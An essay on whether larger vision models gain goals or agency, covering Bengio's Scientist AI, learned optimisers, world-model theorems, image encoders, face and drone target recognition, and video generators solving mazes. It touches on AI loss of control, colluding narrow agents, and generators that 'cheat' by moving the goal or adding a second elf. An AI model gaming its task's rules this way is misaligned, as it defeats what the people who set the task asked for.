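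A classifier can label bicycles without representing anybody's plans. To label a pedestrian "about to cross the road", it has to pick up signs of what the pedestrian intends. Even then, it only has to estimate the intention of the person in the picture.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if perception models never acquire goals by themselves, people may have reasons to give them some. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools, which only inform or advise, will lose out to agents, which act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice. It can also choose which data to collect and which computations to run, which can help it learn better. If companies keep whatever works best, they will replace their tools with agents or convert them.

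*Superintelligent Agents* describes the same pressure at a larger scale. It argues that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and it cites an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion.

This argument is about what developers choose, so it would hold even if scaling did nothing to a model's goals. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find tumours on scans. The hospital might save time if the program also ordered and scheduled follow-up scans and learned from how the patients fared. The developers would have to add actions and a reward, which they could do with a small classifier as well as a large one. Size would matter indirectly, because a more accurate classifier is a better foundation for an agent. The incentive to build an agent also varies by product. A phone's face detector only needs to mark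 faces, so the manufacturer has little to gain from making it act.

### Capability without a general agent

In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that the most capable AI doesn't have to be a general agent. It could instead be comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking the design of a part. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, but none would need a long-term goal for the world. A pedestrian detector would fit easily into such a collection.

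Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer learned optimisers under this arrangement. Each service trains on a restricted task, which keeps N small in their formula, and the services together might still compete with a general system. Branwen's argument poses a difficulty for Drexler's proposal, because a customer may prefer one agent that manages a whole project to 50 services that somebody has to coordinate. If a program coordinates the services and keeps adjusting until the project succeeds, the program and the services may together form an agent. *Superintelligent Agents* accepts that narrow agents with sufficiently limited abilities might be safe to operate, but warns that several of them could collude.

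Systems without goals of their own could still contribute to disasters by serving people's goals. Manipulation may be particularly well suited to narrow AI, because developers can collect a great deal of data on how people respond and human psychology changes slowly enough for the data to stay useful. Political campaigns could use such a system for propaganda, and an interest group could use a stronger version to target particular politicians. Automation could also help a small group hold on to power, because the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Narrow AI might make war more likely if it threatened a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

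*Superintelligent Agents* proposes a general system without goals, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The paper traces loss of control to agency because almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gain influence over its surroundings. A system with no preference among outcomes has no such reason, no matter how much it knows.

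Several features of the design should keep the system from developing goals. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also assigns higher starting probabilities to simpler theories, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to encode a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable. An ordinary image classifier keeps no memory of earlier images even without special design, and its labels leave it little freedom in how to answer.

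Critics doubt that these precautions would be enough for a system as powerful as Scientist AI. A reader's comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that such a system would probably form theories about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the system will suffer the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. *Superintelligent Agents* concedes that a real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and that the risks of agency could return if people asked the system for plans.

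Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, presents non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, he agreed that the approach is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and said that he could have explained this better. The critics' objections apply much less strongly to a classifier, because users cannot ask it for a plan and none of its categories can express a theory about itself.

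### World models without agents

If agents need to understand the world, one might expect that a system with a good enough understanding of it will be an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the premise in *General agents contain world models*. They show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, by which they mean an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action.

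Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Each goal consists of up to n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then work out P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

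√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when n is 101 and at most 0.75 points when n is 10,001.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot must push the door 100 times, aiming for either at most r openings or more than r, and its actions show which it chose. If r is 10, a competent robot aims for more than 10 openings, and if r is 95, at most 95. It switches between the two when r is about 70, so an observer can infer from the switching point how often the door opens.

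An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices. They also tried to recover world models from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

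The converse does not follow, as the game of Go shows. A short program can take any board and any legal move and return the next board, with the captured stones removed. It predicts the result of every move perfectly, so it is a complete world model of the game, but it does not rank any move above another. A player could combine it with a search for winning moves or with a search for the quickest way to lose. A version for a board a million times larger would not rank moves either. *Superintelligent Agents* makes the related point that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while perfect play is beyond any computer.

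Still, a world model is useful for building an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate one can help find good strategies for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A model trained only on recordings may be less useful for this, since it has learned what tends to happen next but not necessarily what would happen if someone chose a different action.

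### From photographs to hours of human activity

Some premises that fail for a photograph classifier hold for a model that predicts what cameras will record over many hours in homes, workshops and offices. Internal search becomes more plausible. Predicting a strong chess player's moves is hard without a way of finding good moves, and a model might predict how a carpenter will assemble an unfamiliar cupboard by working out which orders of assembly are possible. The situations vary more than photographs, they branch at every step, and the model needs a memory to keep track of them. Hubinger and colleagues expect all these conditions to favour learned optimisers.

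Such a model would also almost certainly represent people's goals, because footage of someone walking between rooms for an hour is very hard to predict without some idea of what they are doing. Developers would have more reason to turn it into an agent, since it would have learned how people carry out whole tasks.

A model gains much less from pursuing a goal than from representing one. If the carpenter's screws don't arrive, the carpenter looks for another way to finish the cupboard, while the model only revises its prediction. If most carpenters would give up at this point, the model should predict that this one will too. Any search inside the model has to help predict the person on the screen, so it must produce good moves for a chess master and blunders for a beginner. A model that always steered its predictions towards a finished cupboard would do badly on the many recordings in which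 people leave cupboards half built.

A fixed goal could survive training only if it rarely affected the model's predictions on the recorded footage, so the model would have to acquire a goal that did almost nothing to improve those predictions. The arguments from search and from modelling people explain why a large video model might learn to plan as the people it watches would, but they give much less reason to expect it to form a plan of its own.

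## What larger image models have learned, and the uses that make it dangerous

Engineers have already built image models almost a thousand times larger than ResNet-50. Larger models usually recognise things better, and they pick up information about depth, object boundaries and printed text that nobody labelled for them. The published experiments have found nothing resembling a goal, but they tested perception and would probably have missed one.

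### Scaling with labels

Most large image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and turn each into a token, much as a language model does with pieces of words. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes one with two billion weights that correctly classified 90.45 per cent of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google model with 21.7 billion weights, trained on about four billion images that were labelled semi-automatically from a list of 30,000 labels.

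To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers often freeze its weights and train one extra layer, called a linear probe, on its outputs. The probe can only take weighted sums, so anything it can detect must already be fairly explicit in those outputs. With a probe, ViT-22B scored 89.5 per cent on ImageNet, while a predecessor with 3.9 billion weights scored 89.3. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places, accuracy rose more, from 71.5 to 74.3 per cent.

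The depth results are more surprising, because the training labels only named what was in each picture. On driving scenes, a linear probe on ViT-22B estimated distance to within a factor of 1.25 at 78 per cent of the measured points, compared with 69 per cent for the smaller model. With a more complex readout, ViT-22B reached 91 per cent and the smaller model 89. The smaller encoder therefore already contained much of the information, and the extra size mainly made it easier to extract.

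Recognition was also more human-like in larger models. Most image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", because they rely on texture. When shape and texture conflict in this way, they classify by shape only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people and 87 per cent for a version of ViT-22B further trained on ImageNet.

### Scaling without labels

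In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with one to seven billion weights on two billion web images and no text. They also trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures to captions, on the same images with their captions. They then connected each frozen encoder to the language model Llama-3 8B and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The average score of the caption-free encoders rose steadily with each doubling in size, while the CLIP models mostly stopped improving after three billion weights. At five billion weights and above, the caption-free encoders could do better on average than the CLIP models.

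The encoders improved particularly at reading text and charts, although nobody had supplied the meaning of any word. Web images contain many signs, labels and diagrams. When the researchers trained a two-billion-weight encoder only on the 1.3 per cent of images that contained charts, tables or documents, its reading score rose from 26.8 to 40.4. A seven-billion-weight encoder trained on four times as many images from the full collection scored 39.4, so choosing the right images helped at least as much as the extra size and training.

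The choice of training pictures also determines whether a larger model does better. Fan and colleagues found that larger models did no better when trained on ImageNet alone. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports a similar result for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder from Meta. When both were trained only on ImageNet, a larger version never overtook a smaller one at matching corresponding parts of different objects, even after three times as many training steps.

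DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has 6.7 billion weights (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). Its training data combines a balanced set of 1.69 billion images, selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, with smaller collections. Training rewards the network for giving matching outputs for different crops of the same picture and for predicting the features of hidden patches. With a linear probe, DINOv3 estimated distances in indoor scenes with a typical error of 31 centimetres, compared with 37 for DINOv2. A probe also outlined objects and surfaces more accurately from DINOv3's outputs than from those of any other encoder in the comparison.

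Longer training at first made the outlines worse. Classification kept improving throughout, but after about 200,000 of the million training steps, the network began to give similar features to unrelated patches. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a method they call Gram anchoring. If X holds the features of all the patches in a picture, and X₀ holds those from an earlier version of the network, they add the penalty

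‖X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ‖²

Each entry of X Xᵀ measures how similar two patches are, so the penalty preserves the earlier pattern of similarities but lets the features themselves change. With this correction and sharper images for the earlier network, the score for outlining objects rose from 50.3 to 55.7 out of 100.

Outlining objects is the best-known ability that image models have developed without labels. The original DINO, a much smaller encoder from 2021, gave patches of the same object such similar features that a simple grouping program could pick the object out. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 do far worse on this test. They fed the encoders white noise, which contains no objects, and the newer ones still produced smooth, regular patterns. In real photographs, these patterns obscured the differences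 between objects. Scaling the patterns down, without retraining, raised the share of images in which one DINOv3 model located an object from 27 to 59 per cent.

Siméoni and colleagues had reported that DINOv3 beat the original DINO at finding objects, but they used the largest model, took its features from a different point in the network and tuned the grouping program for each encoder. Lin and colleagues trace the patterns to the part of training that rewards predictions about hidden patches. An ability that nobody trained for can therefore fade when developers change the training objective, even as models get larger.

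*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to a simpler objective. Yang and colleagues hid blocks of two billion web images and trained Pixio, a network with 5.4 billion weights, to fill in the missing pixels. In one example, the network completes a person's reflection, and in another it continues a symmetrical pattern of colours. Yang and colleagues call this early reasoning. The network does have to infer something about the scene, but only to work out what the missing pixels are.

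They also trained a smaller network to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. The smaller network has 631 million weights, and its typical error in estimating indoor depth was 27 centimetres, compared with 32 for a DINOv3 model with 841 million weights. Size is also a poor guide to performance when training methods differ. In the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a DINOv3 encoder with 840 million weights scored 74.7 at outlining the contents of outdoor scenes, while a label-trained encoder with three billion scored 66.1. The two encoders also have different architectures, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

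### How far the scaling experiment has gone

ViT-22B has about 870 times as many weights as ResNet-50. A model a million times larger than ResNet-50 would have to be more than 1,000 times larger than ViT-22B, and recent models have not moved toward that size. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares several families of image-text models, and most of their encoders have 300 to 400 million weights. The largest, in the biggest InternVL3.5 models, has six billion. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats an encoder of roughly 400 million weights as typical of recent advanced models.

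Training collections have continued to grow. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes Meta models trained on more than 15 billion image-text pairs and 10 billion video-hashtag pairs. Distillation may be one reason the encoders stay small. Siméoni and colleagues found that a distilled version of DINOv3 with 300 million weights performed nearly as well as the original on many tasks and needed a fraction of the computation to run.

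By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. ViT-22B processed about three trillion image tokens, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gives 3.9 trillion for DINOv3. The developers of the language models GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 published the corresponding figures.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
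|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (2023) | 21.7 billion | 3.0 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 6.7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 took about 100 times as much computation to train as ViT-22B. Developers of the newest language models rarely publish these figures, but the research institute Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 1,000 times as many as ViT-22B.

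Image encoders have therefore been trained with much less computation than current language models. But ViT-22B used about as much as GPT-3, which could already write short news articles that people had trouble telling from human-written ones. So limited computation can't fully explain why image encoders don't write or persuade. Their training data and the form of their output probably explain much more, and making an encoder larger changes neither.

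### Information that people do not see in an image

Image models can also find information in a picture that experts miss. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' recorded race from medical scans, which radiologists cannot do. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a given racial group than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

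The researchers tested several simple explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density 0.61. The models even worked on X-rays filtered until experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

Later work suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals make and select the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a follow-up later in 2022, used ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer reliably to other hospitals. The results suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups in the data. In 2024 William Lotter found that technical settings, such as those a hospital uses to process X-rays, also influence predictions of race.

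These models learned to detect race because researchers trained them to. The danger is that a model trained to diagnose disease could learn to use the same signal as a shortcut. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in one group of patients, and a developer trains a model on their diagnoses. The model can lower its loss by missing the disease more often in that group too. A radiologist who checks its answers may not notice, because the radiologist can't see the signal. In this example, the developer chose the training target, and a doctor acts on the model's answer.

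Models that work out where a photograph was taken use clues that people can see but rarely know how to use. In 2023 Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford built PIGEON from a CLIP encoder and trained it on about 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 places. PIGEON divides the map into a couple of thousand cells, estimates which cell an image comes from, and refines the position. It named the right country about 92 per cent of the time and placed about 40 per cent of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the true location. It ranked among the top 0.01 per cent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a Street View image comes from.

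Vegetation, road markings and utility poles help show where a picture was taken, and PIGEON's training rewarded it for using them. A journalist could use such a system to check where someone filmed a bombing, and a stalker could use it to find a person's home. In both cases, the user chooses the purpose and decides what to do with the location.

### Abstract puzzles as a vision problem

Depth and location are still facts about a scene, so the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a harder test of whether a vision architecture can reason. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "extend every line until it meets a wall", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

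Li and Xu (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, found that an ordinary vision transformer failed most of these tasks even with a million training examples for each one. After they changed how the network represents positions and objects, it solved more than half of the 400 public tasks almost perfectly, but they trained a separate model for each task. The architecture can therefore represent the rules, but this result doesn't show that a single network can work out a new rule from a few examples, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

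*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) comes closer to doing so. Its method places each grid on a larger canvas and treats the puzzle as translation from one image to another, in which a network chooses the colour of every pixel in the answer. The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch on ARC's training puzzles and additional examples of the same rules, without photographs or text. They then trained it further on each new puzzle's example pairs before it produced an answer. A network with 18 million weights solved 54.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, and a combination of networks solved 60.4 per cent, close to the average for people.

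This is the best evidence so far that a vision architecture can handle abstract rules, but the network is smaller than ResNet-50, so the result offers little evidence about scaling. Much of the search for a new rule also happens during the extra training, when an outside program adjusts the weights to fit the examples. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the search is at least partly in the training process, so success at these puzzles is weak evidence of a learned optimiser inside the network. Language models have since done better on the same version of the benchmark. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on a separate set of puzzles.

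Solving an ARC puzzle also requires no goal beyond producing the correct grid. The network doesn't choose among actions, and its answer to one puzzle doesn't change which puzzle comes next.

### Face recognition

Face recognition and target recognition models far smaller than ViT-22B can contribute to serious harm, because people and other software supply everything the models lack.

A face-recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for the same person more similar and the lists for different people less similar. To search a database, the program compares the new list with every stored one and returns the closest matches. These searches have become very accurate with good photographs. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs on a database of about 12 million people. The best failed to find the right person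 in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014.

The reach of a face recognition system depends on its cameras and database at least as much as on its neural network. Clearview AI says it has collected tens of billions of images from the web, which police can search. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uighurs. The model only sorted faces for officials who had decided to look for members of an ethnic minority. Police connect the model's output to its later input when they question or detain someone because of a match and then point the cameras at that person's contacts.

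A larger database also produces more false matches. If a program confuses two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search through 30 million faces will return 30 strangers on average. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, relying on a program that had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to security footage.

### Target recognition in drones

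In a drone, software can close the loop without a person. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. A detector marks the objects in each camera frame and labels them, for example as trucks or tanks.
2. An operator picks one of the marked objects, or the software picks any object in a category that someone has chosen beforehand.
3. A tracking program follows the chosen object from one frame to the next.
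4. A steering program turns the drone to keep the object in the centre of the picture.
5. The drone moves, the camera records a new frame, and the process repeats until the drone hits the target.

The steering rule can be very simple. To make the drone turn left when the truck does, the program can set the turning rate to *ke*, where *e* is the distance between the target and the centre of the frame and *k* is a constant that an engineer has chosen.

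The whole system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, but the detector is not, because it would mark the same trucks even if the steering program avoided them. If someone changed the chosen category from tanks to ambulances, the system would use the same detector to steer the drone to ambulances.

Ukrainian forces have used this kind of guidance for the last part of a drone's flight, when jamming often cuts the operator's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The operator usually still picks the target, so a person supplies the goal and the software carries it out. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. People would have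 set the goal for those weapons in advance by choosing a category of target, and no one would have needed to confirm the particular target.

Detectors that run on a drone's small computer often have tens of millions of weights or fewer. A larger detector might recognise camouflaged vehicles better or misidentify civilians less often, and distillation could transfer much of that improvement to a network small enough to run on the drone. That would make the weapon more effective without making the detector any more goal-directed. Biological design models raise a similar problem, since people can also use those narrow predictors to cause harm.

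### Limits of testing an encoder

The scaling experiments tested encoders on classification, depth, outlines and questions about pictures. They found no persuasion or planning, but this is only weak evidence that larger encoders lack the relevant abilities, because a depth probe, for example, can only return depths.

Connecting an encoder to a language model lets it express more, but makes it hard to tell which part is responsible for the results. Fan and colleagues changed only the encoder and kept the same training procedure and language model, Llama, which supplies the words, so differences in the scores reflect what each encoder contributes. Researchers could test persuasion in the same way. If a larger encoder made the combined system more persuasive, it might be because it was better at recognising when a listener looked doubtful. This contribution would be dangerous even though the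 encoder could not compose an argument.

To test for planning, researchers could show a frozen encoder pictures of mazes and train a small probe to estimate the length of the shortest route. They could repeat this with encoders of several sizes, and with an untrained network to check how much the probe had learned by itself. If accuracy on unfamiliar mazes rose with encoder size, that would suggest larger encoders compute something about routes. It would not show that they use this information to choose anything. It also would not show whether they found the route step by step, since the probe estimates only the length. Video generators are easier to test for this, because they can show an object moving through the maze.

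## Video generators that solve mazes

If someone gives a video generator a picture of a maze and asks it to move a red circle to the exit, it produces a few seconds of footage in which the circle moves, sometimes along a legal route. Since 2025, several groups have used mazes to test whether video generators can plan. The generators often solve small mazes and usually fail on large ones. Successes are hard to interpret because a language model may have rewritten the instructions, or a separate program may have picked the best of many videos.

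### How a generator removes noise

Most leading video generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover a video from random noise. In training, a program takes a real clip x₀, mixes it with noise ε, and shows the network the mixture

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The noise level t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network also receives a text prompt and often the first frame. It predicts ε − x₀, the noise minus the clip, and the loss is the squared error. The clips are fixed, so this stage of training cannot reward the network for its effects on the world.

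To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, following the network's predictions. Wan2.2-14B, a generator whose weights Alibaba has published, normally takes 40 steps. It works on all the frames together, so the end of the video emerges from the noise at the same time as the beginning. At any step, the program can also calculate the network's current guess of the finished video:

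x̂₀ = xₜ − t v(xₜ, t)

Here v is the network's prediction. If it is exactly right, the noise cancels and leaves x₀. Early guesses are blurry, but they show roughly where things will move, so researchers can watch a route through a maze take shape. The starting noise depends on a random seed, and different seeds can produce very different videos from the same picture and prompt.

### Veo 3 without extra training

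Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and analysed 18,384 videos. They made 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves, and measured performance more systematically on seven other tasks. Veo 3 could outline objects, take things off a pile in a physically sensible order, and show a pair of hands rolling a burrito.

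In the maze test, a red circle had to reach a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked the route. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts. Its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 per cent and often made illegal moves early in the video. Google has not published the size of either model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement came from scaling.

With ten attempts at each maze, a model can solve most mazes even if most of its attempts fail. If the attempts were independent and every maze were equally hard, a success rate of 14 per cent per attempt would solve 78 per cent of the mazes, and Veo 2 would need only 1.5 per cent to reach its score. The real average rates would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100 per cent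 as a sign that it is reliable.

Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as Sudoku, and they treat the two models as a single system. To check the most important results, they gave the pictures to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video generator. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task.

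This makes it unlikely that the rewriter worked out most of the routes. It could still have helped by describing the task more clearly, since Veo 3's performance depends heavily on wording. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt or a different drawing of the same maze might have produced a solution.

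### When the route takes shape

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, largely avoided the language problem. Their main test was Frozen Lake, a grid on which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on the icy lakes. They used the same written prompt for every grid, so the prompt could not contain the route. They also ran the generators themselves, so they could look at the unfinished videos.

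To find out when Wan2.2-14B settles on a route, they counted how many pixels changed in each square of the grid over the course of the video. This gives a list of numbers m, with high values along the elf's path. They then compared the list from an early guess with the one from the finished video:

C = (m_early · m_final) / (‖m_early‖ ‖m_final‖)

C is 1 if the movement has the same distribution over the grid and 0 if there is no overlap. Across 163 mazes of 4×4 squares, C averaged 0.93 after five of the 40 steps and was close to 1 after ten. The 0.93 is an average similarity, not the share of routes that were final. On larger grids, and in a second generator, HunyuanVideo-1.5, the routes also mostly took shape in the first 10 to 15 per cent of the process.

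The researchers next tried to change the elf's route by adding fresh noise to a partly finished video and letting the generator continue. The new route usually resembled the old one, even when they added the noise after the first step. By their measure, routes that branched from one seed differed by at most 25 per cent, while routes from different seeds differed by 68 per cent. The initial noise therefore largely determines which way the elf goes.

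### Picking good routes and joining them together

If an early guess already shows the route, finishing every video is wasteful. Newman and colleagues therefore had the generator start many videos, stop each one after a few steps, and finish only the most promising. With enough computation for ten complete videos, they could preview 73 routes and finish one. A separate program scored each preview as

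1 − d(end, gift) / d(start, gift) − 0.5λ

where d is the distance in squares, ignoring obstacles, and λ is the share of frames that the elf spends on a lake. The program doesn't work out a route, but the researchers tell it where the elf, the gift and the lakes are. The scores were very informative:

| Maze size | Success of randomly chosen videos | Success of the two highest-scoring previews |
|---|---|---|
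| 4×4 | 40.7% | 90.7% |
| 6×6 | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| 8×8 | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| 10×10 | 1.8% | 9.9% |

The length of the route explains most of the decline. Even on large grids, Wan2.2 with screening reliably solved mazes that needed nine moves or fewer, but its success rate fell below 10 per cent on mazes that needed 13 or more. The number of lakes made almost no difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that a five-second video is too short for the elf to walk further.

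They tested this by chaining videos. The scoring program finds the frame where the elf is in a legal position and closest to the gift, and the generator starts a new video from that frame. On mazes of 10 to 13 moves, ordinary sampling succeeded 7 per cent of the time, screening alone 16 per cent, and screening with chaining 67 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because chaining could use three times as much computation as the other two methods. But extra computation without chaining would probably not have matched chaining's success rate, because few single videos contained a complete solution. On mazes of 14 moves or more, chaining raised success only from 2 to 15 per cent, because errors accumulated from one video to the next.

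The prompt asks for a video that ends with the elf touching the gift, and it says to leave the maze unchanged. When the route was long, the model sometimes failed by making the gift slide towards the elf, or by adding a second elf beside the gift to pick it up. Newman and colleagues call this cheating and write that the model puts reaching the goal ahead of obeying the rules. But a video in which the gift moves still matches the requested ending, even though it changes the maze. The behaviour therefore looks like a poor compromise between two parts of a description, and the goal comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

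### Whether this is planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of steps by considering where they lead. A generator could solve many small mazes without planning by always drawing the elf walking straight towards the gift. Newman and colleagues built a few special mazes that help to rule this out. In one type, a wall of lake separated the elf from a gift two squares away, and the shortest legal route took eight moves. The elf still reached the gift by a legal route in 29 per cent of individual videos. When lakes covered more than three-quarters of the grid and left a single narrow corridor, 69 per cent of the videos succeeded. The generator must therefore be using the layout of the maze to some extent.

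In another type of maze, the gift was right next to the elf's square, with a lake on the direct path and a detour of four or five moves around it. Only 6 per cent of the videos succeeded, and in most of the failures the elf walked into the lake. A system that considered where each step led should have found these mazes easier than those with the eight-move detour. Each type had only a handful of mazes, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast suggests that an attractive shortcut can easily override whatever planning the generator does.

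Screening adds a search, but most of it happens outside the generator. Different seeds produce different routes, the scoring program compares them with a goal, and the researchers' code discards the lower-scoring ones. In chaining, the same program also decides where one video ends and the next begins. The rise from 7 to 67 per cent therefore measures the generator and this software together. The generator supplies short routes that are legal often enough for a simple program to find one.

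The generator might also search internally, and researchers disagree about how. Wiedemer and colleagues compare a video's frames to the written steps a language model takes to work through a problem, and call this a "chain of frames". *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that diffusion models reason mainly across the noise-removal steps. In its maze example, several possible paths appear at once in the early steps, the weaker ones fade in the middle steps, and one remains at the end. This looks more like a search than the finished video does, because the elf walks only one path there.

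This finding also seems to conflict with early commitment, but both could be correct. If an early guess showed the final route along with a separate route of the same length at 40 per cent of its strength, Newman and colleagues' similarity score would still be about 0.93. The generator's guesses might therefore include alternative routes for a few steps, even if one route is clearly strongest almost from the start.

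*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of early commitment on a wider range of tasks. It found that later steps mostly refine the first guess, including its mistakes, and seldom correct a wrong move. This would be a serious weakness in a planner, but it doesn't rule out planning. A network with billions of weights can do a lot of computation in a single step, so it could compare routes internally before any became visible.

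### Tests beyond short mazes

Generators do much worse when the problems are longer or more abstract. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied Veo 3 on 12 kinds of problem, from following a path to reading charts. It also tested six models on MME-CoF, a benchmark made from 59 of these problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the videos from 0 to 4. The best generator, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

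Veo 3 scored 1.89 for keeping the picture stable but 0.54 for following the instructions. It could trace a short path with few branches, but it almost always failed on a long path with many. When a task required handling a particular cucumber, it produced a new one instead. Guo and colleagues call its reasoning "pattern-driven, not principle-driven". That describes the path-following failures reasonably well, but some of the other problems require medical terms or precise readings from a table, and failing at them is little evidence about planning.

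He and colleagues designed their benchmark with such objections in mind. They used realistic pictures, because generators more often broke down or ignored the rules when they drew the same kind of problem as an abstract diagram, and chose tasks that fit into a few seconds of video. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video keeps to the rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading generator had solved and another had failed in a trial, so the score doesn't estimate how many everyday problems a generator can solve. Still, the weaknesses persisted in 2026 models, even with familiar-looking pictures.

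Results can change greatly depending on how success is measured. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VR-Bench, which contains five types of maze, including three-dimensional ones and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Sora 2 reached the goal in 75 per cent of ordinary mazes but followed the entire shortest route in only 1.4 per cent. When it reached the goal, its route was on average about four times as long as necessary.

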